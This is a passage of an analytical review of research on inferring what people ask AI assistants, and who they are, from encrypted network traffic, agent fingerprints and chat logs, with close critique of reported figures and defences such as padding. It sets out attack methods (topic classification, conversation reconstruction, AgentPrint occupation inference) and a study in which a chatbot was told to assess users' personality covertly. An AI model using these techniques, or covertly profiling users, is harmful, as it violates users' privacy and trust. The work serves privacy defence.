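Very few real chats are about money laundering, so even a classifier with a low false-alarm rate can be wrong about most of the chats it flags. Suppose one chat in 10,000 is on the topic, and a classifier catches half of those while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of the others. Among a million chats, it would catch 50 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flag about 100 others, so only one flag in three would be correct. For nine flags in ten to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 180,000.

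McDonald and Bar Or give much more alarming estimates for the same ratio. They put precision at 100% for 17 of the 28 models when the classifier catches a fifth of the chats on the topic, and for eight models when it catches half.

However, their test was far too small to measure such low false-alarm rates. It seems to have included about 2,340 ordinary chats, a fifth of the total. The paper doesn't give this number, but the results point to it. For four models, the estimated precision at half of the chats caught is 10.5%, which is what a single false alarm among 2,340 chats would produce:

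0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,340) = 10.5%.

A precision of "100%" therefore means that the classifier raised no false alarms in a sample of about this size, and a single false alarm would have reduced the estimate to about 10%. The estimates may combine several overlapping trials, which would make them somewhat more reliable. But even if a classifier had raised no false alarms on all 11,716 ordinary questions, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as one in 3,900, which would reduce precision to only 16%.

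McDonald and Bar Or say their estimates are extrapolated from the test and should be read conservatively. Microsoft also calls them projections in its announcement of the research, but it tells readers that an eavesdropper could work with practically no false alarms, a claim the data can't support.

An observer who can link many chats to one person is in a stronger position because they can wait for more than one flag. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, someone who has 20 ordinary chats has a 0.2% risk of one false flag, but only about a one in 500,000 risk of two if the errors are independent. They may not be, since a law student who often asks whether things are illegal could set off the same false alarm repeatedly.

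### Padding, batching and injected packets

Weiss and colleagues had suggested that providers add random padding to each message, send tokens in groups, or wait and send the whole answer at once. Cloudflare, which also hosts AI models, began padding its messages in March 2024. Carlini and Nasr proposed sending tokens at a constant rate, with empty messages whenever no token is ready. They estimated that one message every 80 milliseconds would add less than 10% to the data sent and delay each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds.

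McDonald and Bar Or tested padding, grouping (which they call batching), and injecting fake packets at random moments. They summarised the results for GPT-4o mini, which was both highly vulnerable and hard to protect.

| Defence | Provider | Score without it | Score with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random padding | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
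| Injected packets | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

They measured padding on Microsoft's live service and simulated the other two defenses, batching and packet injection, on recorded traffic. In the simulation, batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tried. But batching may not be enough on a real service, since Alibaba's already averaged 4.4 tokens at a time and the attack still scored 99.1% on it. Injecting packets doubled or tripled traffic. It cut the attack's score using packet sizes from 90% to 72% for xAI's Grok 3 mini, but did not lower it for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

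McDonald and Bar Or judge that padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques. This is hard to reconcile with their description of Claude 3 Haiku's 91.2% as a substantial risk, because the padded service still scored 92.9%. They could still be right, because a score in the low nineties can go with very poor precision when a topic is rare. Microsoft's GPT-4o mini scored 93.4% in the main test, but the classifier's estimated precision was only 0.4% when it had to catch half of the chats on the topic. The researchers don't report precision for the padded traffic, which would be needed to settle the question.

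The two researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI changed their services in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI added a field of random text, of varying length, to each streamed message. Microsoft copied this, and Mistral did something similar. Some providers declined to act and others never replied. All of the main scores come from before the fixes, so they show how exposed these services were in 2025, not now.

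### Apps that undo their supplier's protection

A provider's defence protects only the connection the provider controls. In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted assistant services into seven common arrangements and found only one fully protected, the chatbots that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves. These chatbots combined batching with padding and sent large messages, and the researchers did not attack them.

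They attacked examples of the other six arrangements, including chatbots that other companies build on a provider's model. For example, a company that offers a medical chatbot based on GPT receives the answers from OpenAI in batches, but its own server commonly sends the text to the user's browser one token at a time. Someone on the user's Wi-Fi can then see the length of each token, even if OpenAI hid it.

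The researchers sent thousands of medical and legal questions to each service and trained a classifier to identify each question's topic. The medical questions covered ten diseases and the legal questions covered ten kinds of contract clause, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Service | Medical topics | Legal topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | 98% | 93% |
| DeepSeek's API | 94% | 89% |
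| OpenAI's API (GPT-4o) | 73% | 81% |
| A chatbot built on GPT | 92% | 89% |

The classifier was right 86% to 92% of the time on two services the researchers hosted themselves. It also handled more topics when it had more training data. With 100 kinds of clause and 80,000 examples, it reached 92% on the GPT-based chatbot and 80% on OpenAI's API.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a cruder signal, the number of tokens that arrive together. This was enough to identify 54% to 73% of topics for DeepSeek, but was no better than guessing for GPT. In their simulation, padding left the classifier with only this signal, so it would protect a GPT-based chatbot almost completely and a DeepSeek-based one only partly. The protection for GPT may be weaker than this suggests, because McDonald and Bar Or learned something from the exact times of GPT-4o mini's messages. Adding enough fake packets to increase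 the total by 20% lowered accuracy by only about two points on average. The total had to double before accuracy fell below 40% for every simulated service.

In the second half of the study, the attacker tries to recover the whole conversation. The attacker first collects conversations with the same service and finds those whose traffic most resembles the victim's. Using these as a guide, one language model writes an answer whose words fit the observed lengths, and another guesses the question. The attacker sends the guessed question to the service, checks whether the traffic now looks more like the victim's, and tries again. Provider fees for 1,200 victim conversations came to $55, not counting computing time.

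Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 95%, counting a reconstruction as successful if it is at least 50% similar to the original. This rate is less alarming than it seems because the conversations the attacker started from were already very similar to the victims'. The table compares these starting conversations with the final reconstructions on two of the study's measures, each with a maximum of 1.

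| | Stored conversations | After reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical answers, similarity in characters | 0.32 | 0.33–0.85 |
| Legal answers, similarity in characters | 0.42 | 0.49–0.94 |
| Medical questions, similarity in meaning | 0.94 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Legal questions, similarity in meaning | 0.47 | 0.54–0.58 |

The medical questions all followed one template, so any stored question was a close match and the attack added almost nothing. Averaged over all the measures, the stored conversations score about 0.69 for medicine and 0.52 for law. An attacker who skipped the reconstruction would therefore often have been counted as successful too.

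The legal answers are much better evidence. On three of the six services, all chatbots that sent tokens one at a time, the reconstructions reached 0.86 or more in characters, from a starting point of 0.42, so the traffic must have supplied a good deal of the wording. The figure was only 0.49 on OpenAI's API, which groups tokens. These attacks assumed that the attacker knew which service the victim was using and had thousands of questions from the same collection as the victim's. Someone who asks a general assistant about unrelated subjects, such as a divorce, a rash and a holiday, would be a harder target.

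### Six kinds of request

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) provides a dataset for comparing attacks under the same conditions. It contains 60,000 exchanges with ten small models, which the researchers ran on their own server. They wrote ten prompts in each of six categories (summaries, programming, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanations and requests a model should refuse) and sent each prompt 100 times to every model.

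For each model, the researchers trained a classifier on 48 of the prompts and tested it on the other 12. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time.

| Traffic used | Category identified |
| --- | --- |
| Request only | 51.7% |
| Response only | 67.4% |
| Both | 65.1% |

The 51.7% is misleading because request length differed between categories. A typical encrypted request was 1,388 bytes in the longest category and between 78 and 283 bytes in the others. A request for a summary normally includes the text to summarise. The classifier could therefore get many answers right from length alone, without detecting the kind of thinking involved. This would fail with a user who asks in one line for a summary of a famous novel, or who pastes a long program and asks what is wrong with it. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore treat the response as the fairer test. Adding the request to the response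 didn't help, perhaps because the classifier relied on lengths that didn't carry over to new prompts.

The abstract and introduction give 76.7% for identifying the category, but none of the detailed results match this. The other headline figures don't match either. Accuracy for identifying which model produced the traffic is 97.7% in the headline figures and 95.7% in the main results, and for identifying the task of a team of AI agents it is 90.7% and 86.0%. The abstract also reports 2,838 usable runs by agent teams, while the methods section reports 3,970. The headline figures probably come from a different version of the data or the analysis. The 67.4% figure is safer to use because the paper explains how the researchers obtained it.

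Even that figure is less certain than 60,000 exchanges would suggest. Sending one prompt 100 times shows how much a model's answers vary, but gives no information about other prompts. With only 60 different prompts, the margin of error could be as much as 12 points either way. The classifier's performance also varied by category, from 80% of cases recognised in the best to 53% in the worst. It most often confused programming with mathematics, since both tend to produce long, step-by-step answers.

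The server sent each piece of text separately, with no padding, so the benchmark represents an unprotected service. On prompts that the classifier had not seen, the traffic alone was usually enough to tell the ten models apart, and accuracy was still 92% with 20 models. This weakens the objection that the other attacks require the observer to know the model in advance. But a company can change its model or its servers at any time, and a classifier trained on the old ones may stop working.

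### Real conversations on current services

Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers for four models and tested them again over the following month. The classifiers for two Claude models kept working, and the one for GPT-4 slowly got worse. The one for GPT-3.5 worked well until near the end of the month, when it suddenly became no better than guessing. So an observer would have to keep collecting new samples from every service they wanted to watch.

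Nobody appears to have repeated these attacks on the late-2026 versions of the leading commercial assistants. The benchmark used models on the researchers' own server, and *Detecting Shadow AI*, from November 2026, still relies on the earlier results for chat traffic. Since Whisper Leak, several providers have added padding and most have replaced the models it tested, so the published scores may be too high for a service with padding. McDonald and Bar Or also found that their classifiers kept improving with more training data, which means the scores could be too low for a service without padding.

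Real conversations also differ from the ones in the experiments. Whisper Leak and the benchmark used single questions, and Weiss and colleagues tested only the first answer in each dialogue. People ask follow-up questions, change the subject and leave a chat open for hours. More messages helped Carlini and Nasr, but their simulated users stayed on one topic. The benchmark also assumes that the observer can tell where each exchange begins and ends, which is harder when a VPN mixes the chat with the phone's other traffic.

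*Detecting Shadow AI*, a paper on finding AI agents that employees run without permission, lists the practical difficulties of this kind of surveillance. The observer needs a recording point on the network and separately trained classifiers for each agent and provider. The result is only a probability, and it isn't tied to a particular user. A mobile carrier would find this easier than most observers, because it already carries the traffic and knows whose phone it comes from. Its main work would be keeping the classifiers up to date and checking false alarms.

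## From an agent's traffic to its user's occupation

The experiments on chat traffic tried to recover what a conversation was about. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, tried to learn something about the person having it. Their system, AgentPrint, first recognises which AI agents someone uses and then infers what kind of job that person has. An agent in this sense is an assistant that can act as well as write, for example by searching the web, running code or calling another company's service. (This team is separate from the Zhang and colleagues who wrote *NETECHO*.)

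### Why agents are easier to recognise

An ordinary chat answer arrives as a fairly even stream of small messages, while an agent's answer has distinct stages. When one agent in the study drew a diagram, it streamed a description of the layout and then sent the whole layout to an outside service. The connection went quiet for a long time before the user's browser made a few last requests. An agent that generated pictures also wrote some text and paused, but its pause ended in a large burst of data. An agent that searched for academic papers called an outside service almost at once and then streamed a long summary.

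The tools run on OpenAI's servers, so an observer on the user's Wi-Fi sees only the pauses and bursts that the searches cause in the user's connection. *ANT* (2026), a dataset of agent traffic from the user's side, shows a similar pattern, with bursts near the start of each step the agent takes.

Zhang and colleagues contrast this with text-only chatbots, whose metadata, they write, "reveals little beyond conversation length or frequency". But the classifiers in Whisper Leak and in the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues could often recognise the topic or the kind of request from chat traffic. In their supplement, Zhang and colleagues argue that providers pad messages and send tokens in batches, which has largely defeated attempts to reconstruct conversations. That may be true of the wording, but topics are harder to hide, and padding lowered Whisper Leak's score only slightly. *Detecting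 Shadow AI* cites the chat and agent results together as evidence that encrypted traffic from language models remains informative.

Agents add a signal that padding barely affects, because a few extra bytes per message can't hide a long wait or the arrival of a picture.

### Recognising 50 agents

Zhang and colleagues worked with GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that people build and share through OpenAI's store. They chose 50 of the most popular and left out any that used no tools, such as a language teacher that behaved like ordinary ChatGPT.

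An agent's traffic is distinctive only when the agent does the task it specializes in. An email-writing agent may answer a casual health question like any chatbot. So the researchers prepared 150 prompts per agent, meant to trigger its main functions. They first asked the agent what it could do, who might need that, and what such a person would type. An agent for drawing diagrams, for example, listed six kinds it could produce. The researchers then refined the prompts using the agent's public description and some trial conversations. They also varied the length of the prompts and gave similar agents the same ones, so that the prompt alone wouldn't identify the agent.

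Automated browsers in Singapore sent the prompts while the researchers recorded the traffic. The researchers excluded text-only conversations of fewer than 500 characters, which left 7,311 recordings of the 50 agents. They divided each recording into 1,800 equal time slots and counted the packets and bytes sent in each direction per slot, which gives 7,200 numbers per recording. They then trained a neural network to identify the agent from these numbers. The network was adapted from Robust Fingerprinting, one of the website attacks tested on Tor traffic. The table gives its F1 score, averaged over the agents.

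| Traffic used | Only the 50 agents | With unfamiliar agents added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connection to OpenAI | 0.824 | 0.812 |
| All connections during the session | 0.866 | 0.848 |

The other connections helped because some agents send their users to particular outside websites.

These scores come from favourable conditions. The agents all had tools, the prompts made them use those tools, and the user did nothing else online meanwhile. The test with unfamiliar agents was also easy, because the researchers had only 428 recordings of them. In October 2024, OpenAI's store held about 755,000 GPTs, which had taken part in more than 172 million conversations. The 50 agents accounted for about 48 million of these, or 28%, based on a count from August. In real traffic, most sessions would therefore involve an agent the classifier had not been trained on, even excluding ordinary ChatGPT use.

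A later test suggests that the method does not transfer easily. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentPrint to four newer agents and used it to guess the broad category of a user's private information. It was right 43% of the time on single questions from StackExchange and 16% on longer dialogues with invented users. Guessing this category is a different task from identifying an agent, and Liang and colleagues warn that their adaptation may have weakened the attack.

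### From agents to occupations

The second half of AgentPrint needs only a list of the agents someone uses. It relies on O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks 923 occupations down into detailed work activities. A language model judged whether each agent would help with each activity. The similarity between an agent and an occupation is then

2 × (activities they share) / (agent's activities + occupation's activities).

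An agent that helps with 40 activities, 15 of which belong to an occupation with 20, has a similarity of 30/60, or 0.5.

The researchers sorted the occupations into groups with similar activities, such as managers, medical workers and technologists. (The text gives 12 groups, but the tables list only 11.) They then calculated each agent's affinity with each group, meaning how far its similarity to the group's occupations exceeds what its overall similarity to all occupations would predict. Some groups attract nearly every agent, so the final score compares the agent with the others:

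R = log (group's share of this agent's affinity / group's share of all agents' affinity).

If medical workers account for 10% of all agents' affinity but 30% of one agent's, that agent scores log 3 (about 1.10) for medicine. A coding agent with a 5% share scores log 0.5 (about −0.69).

To guess a user's group, AgentPrint adds up the scores of the user's agents, giving more weight to those used more often. The i-th most used agent has weight α(1 − α)^(i−1), where α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, someone who mostly uses the medical agent and sometimes the coding agent scores 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.25 × 0.69, or about 0.38, for medicine. The group with the highest total is the first guess.

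Because no step uses data from real users, the attack requires few resources, but it also depends on how a language model matches tools to jobs.

### Simulated users

Zhang and colleagues had a language model describe an imagined working day in each of the 923 occupations. Another model then ranked, from a list of 55 agents, the five that would help most with that day's work. They repeated this to get six simulated users per occupation.

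The researchers withheld O*NET's lists of tasks and activities from the models that generated the fictional users, so the two halves of the test did not share data directly. But they used a language model to determine both which agents a nurse would pick and which agents help with nursing, so the test partly measures agreement among language models.

The main result covers 3,306 simulated users in the 551 occupations where language models could help with a large part of the work. The table also includes 49 real participants. Three random guesses among 12 groups would include the right one 25% of the time. Always guessing the three most common groups is a stronger baseline, which the paper doesn't report but readers can calculate from the group sizes.

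| | First guess right | Right group in first two | Right group in first three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentPrint, 3,306 simulated users | 41.2% | 63.4% | 73.9% |
| Naming the commonest groups | 21.2% | 39.2% | 51.7% |
| AgentPrint, 49 participants | 46.3% | 60.1% | 69.1% |
| Naming the commonest groups | 26.5% | 51.0% | 67.3% |

For the simulated users, AgentPrint's gain with three guesses is 22 percentage points, rather than the 49 measured against random guessing. AgentPrint doesn't use group sizes, though, so it is also fair to weight every group equally. Its average accuracy is then 57%, against 27% for naming any three of the 11 groups.

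Accuracy varied widely by occupation. AgentPrint's first guess was right for 83% of medical workers and 80% of managers, but for only 3% of scientists and researchers. Even with three guesses, it found the right group for only 32% of teachers.

Three-guess accuracy fell to 58.9% across all 923 occupations and 5,538 simulated users. This implies an accuracy of only about 37% for the 2,232 users outside the main group. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to machinists and operators, whose work has little to do with the available agents. They don't give the size of each group for the full set, so the stronger baseline could be from 31% to 71%, and whether 58.9% beats it is unclear.

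### The 49 participants

According to the supplement, the 69.1% is based on which agents people said they were likely to use, not on their recorded traffic, though the abstract presents it as a result for real users. The researchers used Prolific, a website for finding study participants, to recruit 49 people who had used language models. The participants looked at the 55 agents, chose those they would be likely to use in their daily work, and ranked their top five. The researchers gave these rankings to AgentPrint, repeatedly swapping positions at random to imitate mistakes in recognising agents. They based the swap rate on the 0.866 from the traffic experiment.

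With three guesses, AgentPrint reached 69.1% accuracy, hardly better than the baseline. Managers, technologists, and clerical and service workers made up 33 of the 49 participants, so always guessing those three groups would be right for 67.3%, a difference of less than one person.

The first guess is much better evidence. It was right for about 23 of the 49 people, while always guessing the most common group would have been right for 13. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The study supports the claim that people in different lines of work would choose different agents, and that their choices carry some information about their occupation. It doesn't show that an observer could recover those choices from the participants' traffic, or that people actually use the agents they said they would.

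### How errors build up and what repetition can fix

As with apps, mistakes in recognising the agents carry over into the guess about the user. If the classifier recognises each agent with probability 0.866, it gets all five of a user's agents right only 0.866⁵, or 49%, of the time. In the simulations, accuracy on occupation rose almost in proportion to accuracy on agents.

Repeated observation offsets much of this. If someone uses the same agent ten times and the classifier's errors are independent, it will identify that agent correctly at least six times in more than 99% of cases. A mobile carrier could easily collect ten sessions, but a café probably couldn't. AgentPrint also became more accurate as more of a user's agents were visible, for both simulated and real users.

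The errors won't be fully independent, however, because the classifier tended to confuse general-purpose agents that mostly write text, and it would probably do so in every session. These errors may do less harm than the random swaps in the simulation, because similar agents often indicate similar jobs.

An observer who sees someone use a medical agent a hundred times still doesn't know whether that person is a doctor or a patient. Zhang and colleagues say that traffic from a disease-diagnosis agent could reveal that someone is a doctor, but elsewhere they treat the use of a doctor-consultation agent as a sign of illness. Their study avoided this problem because participants chose agents only for work. The method also needs people to use several specialised agents. Someone who does everything through one general assistant gives the observer no list of agents to rank, although the observer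 might still recognise activities such as generating images.

### Health, politics, age and personality

The only trait Zhang and colleagues tested on users was occupation. To explore what other traits an agent might reveal, they had a language model judge what someone could infer from the mere use of each of 12,432 popular GPTs.

| Trait | Agents that suggest a specific value | Agents that suggest only a broader category |
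| --- | --- | --- |
| Occupation | 25.6% | 54.8% |
| Education | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Health | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Religion | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Gender | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Politics | 0.2% | 0.7% |

These are judgements about the agents' names and descriptions, not tests on people. If they are right, an observer could rarely infer someone's health or politics this way, but could sometimes be fairly confident if the person used an agent made for one illness or political cause.

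In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) tried to infer many user traits at once. They studied agents that run on the user's own computer and visit websites directly, typically 70 to 140 domains per question. Some people run agents this way for privacy, but an observer on the network can then see domain names that would stay hidden if the provider did the browsing. Jeong and colleagues assume that no VPN, encrypted DNS or ECH hides these names.

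The test used 35 invented people with 32 traits each. For each person, a language model wrote three to five questions for each of seven sessions, working in five of the traits openly or by implication. Another model then guessed as many of the 32 traits as it could from the domains. The scoring scale ran from 0 to 1, with partial credit for near misses. Employment status scored 0.88, sex and religion between 0.73 and 0.77, and political views between 0.66 and 0.70. Age was not among the 15 traits with the highest scores.

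Jeong and colleagues describe even the lower of these scores as well above random, but they report no baseline. The highest score was 0.98, for whether the person had health insurance, and veteran status scored 0.90. If the invented people resemble American adults, most of whom have insurance and are not veterans, guessing "insured" and "not a veteran" for everyone would score about as well.

The averages are also hard to reconcile. Thirteen of the 16 demographic traits scored at least 0.66, so the average for all 16 should be at least 0.61, but the paper gives 0.45. The two calculations may treat unanswered traits differently. The benefit of repeated observation is clearer. With three sessions, most of the invented people had 6 to 10 traits scoring above 0.7, and with seven sessions the typical number was 12 to 14.

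*How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees much more than encrypted traffic. The observer runs a service that an agent calls, or a gateway that handles all such calls, and can read each request and reply. From the records of one task, a language model correctly inferred 26% of the attributes of 1,000 invented users, compared with 18% when it guessed without any records. With records from four tasks, it correctly inferred 33%. The model was right about religious belief 50% of the time.

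The improvement came from the text of the requests and replies. Given only the tools' names and descriptions and the order of the calls, the model got 14.5% right, which is worse than guessing. A network observer would normally see even less. This result doesn't refute AgentPrint, though, because AgentPrint depends on people choosing different agents. Duan and colleagues gave every user four tasks, one each in travel, health, shopping and career learning, so the choice of tools could reveal little about the person.

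Unlike the network, a website can see which page an agent opens. In one test from *AgentTell* (2026), a browser agent was working for a clinical nurse specialist. It could have completed its task by opening a page of general resources, but it opened the page for clinicians, so the site's log revealed the user's occupation.

None of these studies establishes that assistant traffic reveals personality. Jeong and colleagues included the Big Five among their 32 traits but gave no separate result for them, only an average of 0.56 across a set of seven traits that also included ideology and political views. Personality had five levels, so a guess of "average" is never more than two levels off and always earns at least 0.5. The people were also invented, and their personalities came from written profiles rather than questionnaires. PersonaFingerprint has the same limitation, because Song and colleagues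 recruited no participants. Nobody appears to have compared the traffic of real assistant users with their scores on a personality test.

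## What conversations and provider logs reveal

An assistant's provider holds the text of its users' conversations. Researchers who obtained such text have compared real users' behavior with their answers to a personality questionnaire, which the studies of assistant traffic have not done.

### The four views, applied to an assistant

Park and colleagues' four views of phone traffic (times, headers, domain categories and page text) all have equivalents for an assistant, but different parties hold them.

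| View | Equivalent for an assistant | Wi-Fi operator or carrier | Provider | Third party with the provider's logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Times | When someone sends messages and how long sessions last | Yes, approximately | Yes | Usually |
| Headers | Message sizes, device, model and features used | Sizes and directions only | Yes | Depends on the logs |
| Categories | What each conversation is about | Only the assistant's name, unless fingerprinting works | Yes, by sorting the text | From titles or text, if the logs have them |
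| Text | What the person typed and the assistant answered | No | Yes | Only if the logs have conversations |

All three observers can have timestamps, but not the same ones. The provider can follow an account from phone to laptop and from home to office. A carrier sees only what one phone sends over mobile data, but it also sees when the phone uses every other app.

### One domain for every topic

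Someone who looks up a rash, a divorce lawyer and a Bible passage will usually visit three sites, and a carrier that can read domain names learns something from each. If the same person asks ChatGPT all three questions, the carrier sees one domain three times. Domain categories were the set of features that predicted personality most consistently in Park and colleagues' study, but a domain profile built from conversations with an assistant would have only one entry.

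A log entry showing that someone used ChatGPT can cover many kinds of use. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist when the service had 700 million weekly users, found that 28.3% of conversations sought guidance, 28.1% concerned writing and 21.3% sought information, according to the summary *What ChatGPT Users Want*.

The network observer can still recover some topics through traffic fingerprinting. When an agent runs on the user's own computer, the observer can also see it contact dozens of websites directly, as in the experiments by Jeong and colleagues.

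The provider gains much more information about users than the network loses. A clinic's site and a law firm's site each hold one piece of a person's life, but an assistant's provider can hold both in one account. Users also write their side of the conversation themselves, whereas Park and colleagues analysed pages that other people had written. A visit to a page about diabetes doesn't show whether the reader has diabetes or is writing an essay about it, but someone who asks an assistant about "my blood sugar" makes clear that the question concerns their own health. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes conversation histories as "a rich repository of private information".

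### What people disclose in real chats

*Trust No Bot* (2024) examined conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with a language model. Users did not have to create an account or enter personal information, but many still disclosed deeply personal matters. The researchers reported the sensitive examples they found to the collection's maintainers.

Zaman and Garimella (2026) give more precise figures in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. In February 2026, they paid ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete histories and fill in a survey. A language model, Llama 3.3, then labelled all 1.24 million messages the users had written. It found personal information in 34.5% of them and assigned each of those to one of 20 categories. The table converts the paper's percentages into messages per 1,000.

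| Category | Messages per 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Job and education | 87 |
| Lifestyle and habits | 65 |
| Mental state, personality and mood | 40 |
| Location and mobility | 38 |
| Wealth and salary | 20 |
| Physical health | 13 |
| Religion | 10 |
| Account credentials | 6 |
| Political views | 5 |
| Age | 5 |
| Mental health | 5 |
| Gender | 1 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.4 |

People rarely stated their age or gender. They mostly disclosed personal information while asking for help with their studies, money, relationships or health. The collection is so large that even rare kinds of disclosure appear many times, and about 8,000 messages contained account credentials.

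Half of the users made their first disclosure within the first 14% of their history. Users kept disclosing at about the same rate later, since the first half of a history contained 52% of its disclosures on average. A long history therefore reveals much more than a single chat. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) also cites research in which leaks of personal attributes accumulate over repeated interactions.

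The 34.5% figure depends on the judgement of one language model. Zaman and Garimella read 200 of the flagged messages, mainly to check that the categories fitted, and noted that a riddle in the first person is not a disclosure. People also paste in other people's letters and essays, so the details in a message may not be about the user. People willing to sell their complete chat histories may not be typical users either, since they are probably less worried about privacy than most people or have less to hide. The mix of categories also varies between countries, with mental state making up 17% of the flagged messages in Brazil and 5% to 10% elsewhere.

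### Age, gender and country from the remaining text

A language model can also infer what people haven't stated. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) drew wide attention to this. In the study, GPT-4 read the comments of 520 Reddit users and guessed eight attributes, including age, income and location. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that points to Melbourne. Human readers had supplied the correct answers, so the test mostly covered attributes that a careful person could also have worked out, but GPT-4 was far faster and cheaper.

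*Position* (2025), a review of privacy risks from language models, puts indirect inference at only 5.8% of published work. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), tools that remove names do little to prevent such inference, because a unique landmark can identify a city as well as its name does.

Zaman and Garimella removed from ChatGPT histories every message in which Llama 3.3 had found a personal disclosure, then asked the same model to infer the age bracket, gender and country of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. The paper reports the share of each group that the model identified, and the figures below are derived from those shares.

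| | Accuracy | Always naming the largest group | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy of always naming the largest group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 76% | 66% | 70% | 50% |
| Age (four brackets) | 52% | 40% | 39% | 25% |
| Country | 81% | 43% | 76% | 25% |

ChatGPT histories without their open disclosures were no better a guide to gender than a list of apps, at least for this model, which dates from 2024. Seneviratne and colleagues also reached a balanced accuracy of 70%, using only lists of about 40 installed apps. For age, the model barely beat a much simpler classifier, with an F1 score of 0.51 against 0.48.

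Country was easier to infer, even though the model had no list of the four countries. But most Brazilians can be identified because they write in Portuguese, and other obvious clues may have remained after the clean-up. According to the paper's introduction, software removed names of people and places, but the methods section describes that software as a tool for counting disclosures, and only in English. If the methods section is right, a message about traffic in Lagos could have stayed in the data.

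Zaman and Garimella also report that the first 5% of a history was typically enough to identify gender and country. They measured this only for users whom the model eventually got right, and recorded the earliest point after which its answer stayed correct. By that measure, a program that always answered "man" would have identified every man in the study from the first 5%. The model needed a median of 20% of the history for women, who were harder for it to identify.

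The model's errors followed a pattern. Zaman and Garimella reviewed 600 of its written explanations and found that it associated technical subjects with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and contemporary interests with youth. It misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men and correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. It also misclassified about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis. According to the introduction, the model labelled all of these Nigerians and Pakistanis American or British. That would be about 140 people, but the paper counts only 113 such labels in a prediction run. The model also wrongly labelled nearly 60 people as Indian, probably including many of the misclassified Pakistanis.

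A company that relied on such guesses would therefore expose some users and misjudge others. It would profile a male programmer in India accurately, but might show a female programmer advertisements and recommendations meant for men.

### Chats compared with searches and videos

For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella also had Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. The table shows F1 scores averaged across the groups, weighted by group size.

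| | Vote in 2024 | Age bracket | Education | Income | Religion | Gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Google searches | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| YouTube searches | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| YouTube viewing | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

The scores for gender look high because 174 of the 212 people were men, and calling everyone a man would have scored 0.74. With so few people, each score could easily be off by six or seven points, so most of the differences between ChatGPT and Google mean little. The 23-point gap for voting between ChatGPT and YouTube viewing is more convincing.

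Zaman and Garimella conclude that ChatGPT histories are about as useful for profiling as search histories, and the data support that. They analysed each source separately, so it remains unknown how much better a company could profile people by using several sources together. Google could find out, because it runs a search engine, YouTube and an assistant.

### Personality from chats that probe for it

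Whether a conversation reveals personality depends heavily on who steers it. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each exchange 15 messages with a chatbot based on GPT-4. They instructed the chatbot either to assess the user's Big Five traits without revealing that it was doing so or to get to know the user as if at a first meeting, or they told it only that it was a helpful assistant, which is close to how people ordinarily use ChatGPT.

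GPT-4 then read each transcript and scored the user's personality, and the researchers compared its scores with those from a 60-item questionnaire. The last column of the table gives the chance of placing someone in the correct half, calculated from the average correlation with the formula used earlier for the Munich phone data.

| Chatbot's instruction | Average correlation | Range over traits and groups | Correct half |
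| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assess personality covertly | 0.44 | 0.25 to 0.64 | 65% |
| Get to know the user | 0.22 | 0.07 to 0.37 | 57% |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.21 | 54% |

An ordinary chat of 15 messages therefore reveals very little about personality. The Munich project's 0.37, from a month of phone data, was about three times as high. But a chatbot that asked a few covert questions inferred personality more accurately than the phone data did. Users found it about as natural and pleasant as the chatbot that was only getting to know them, and preferred both to the helpful assistant.

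Half of the users were told to hold a natural conversation and half could use the chatbot however they liked, but this made no significant difference. The company that writes an assistant's hidden instructions therefore has more influence than the user over how much of the user's personality comes out. The experiment doesn't show that any provider tells its assistant to draw out personality.

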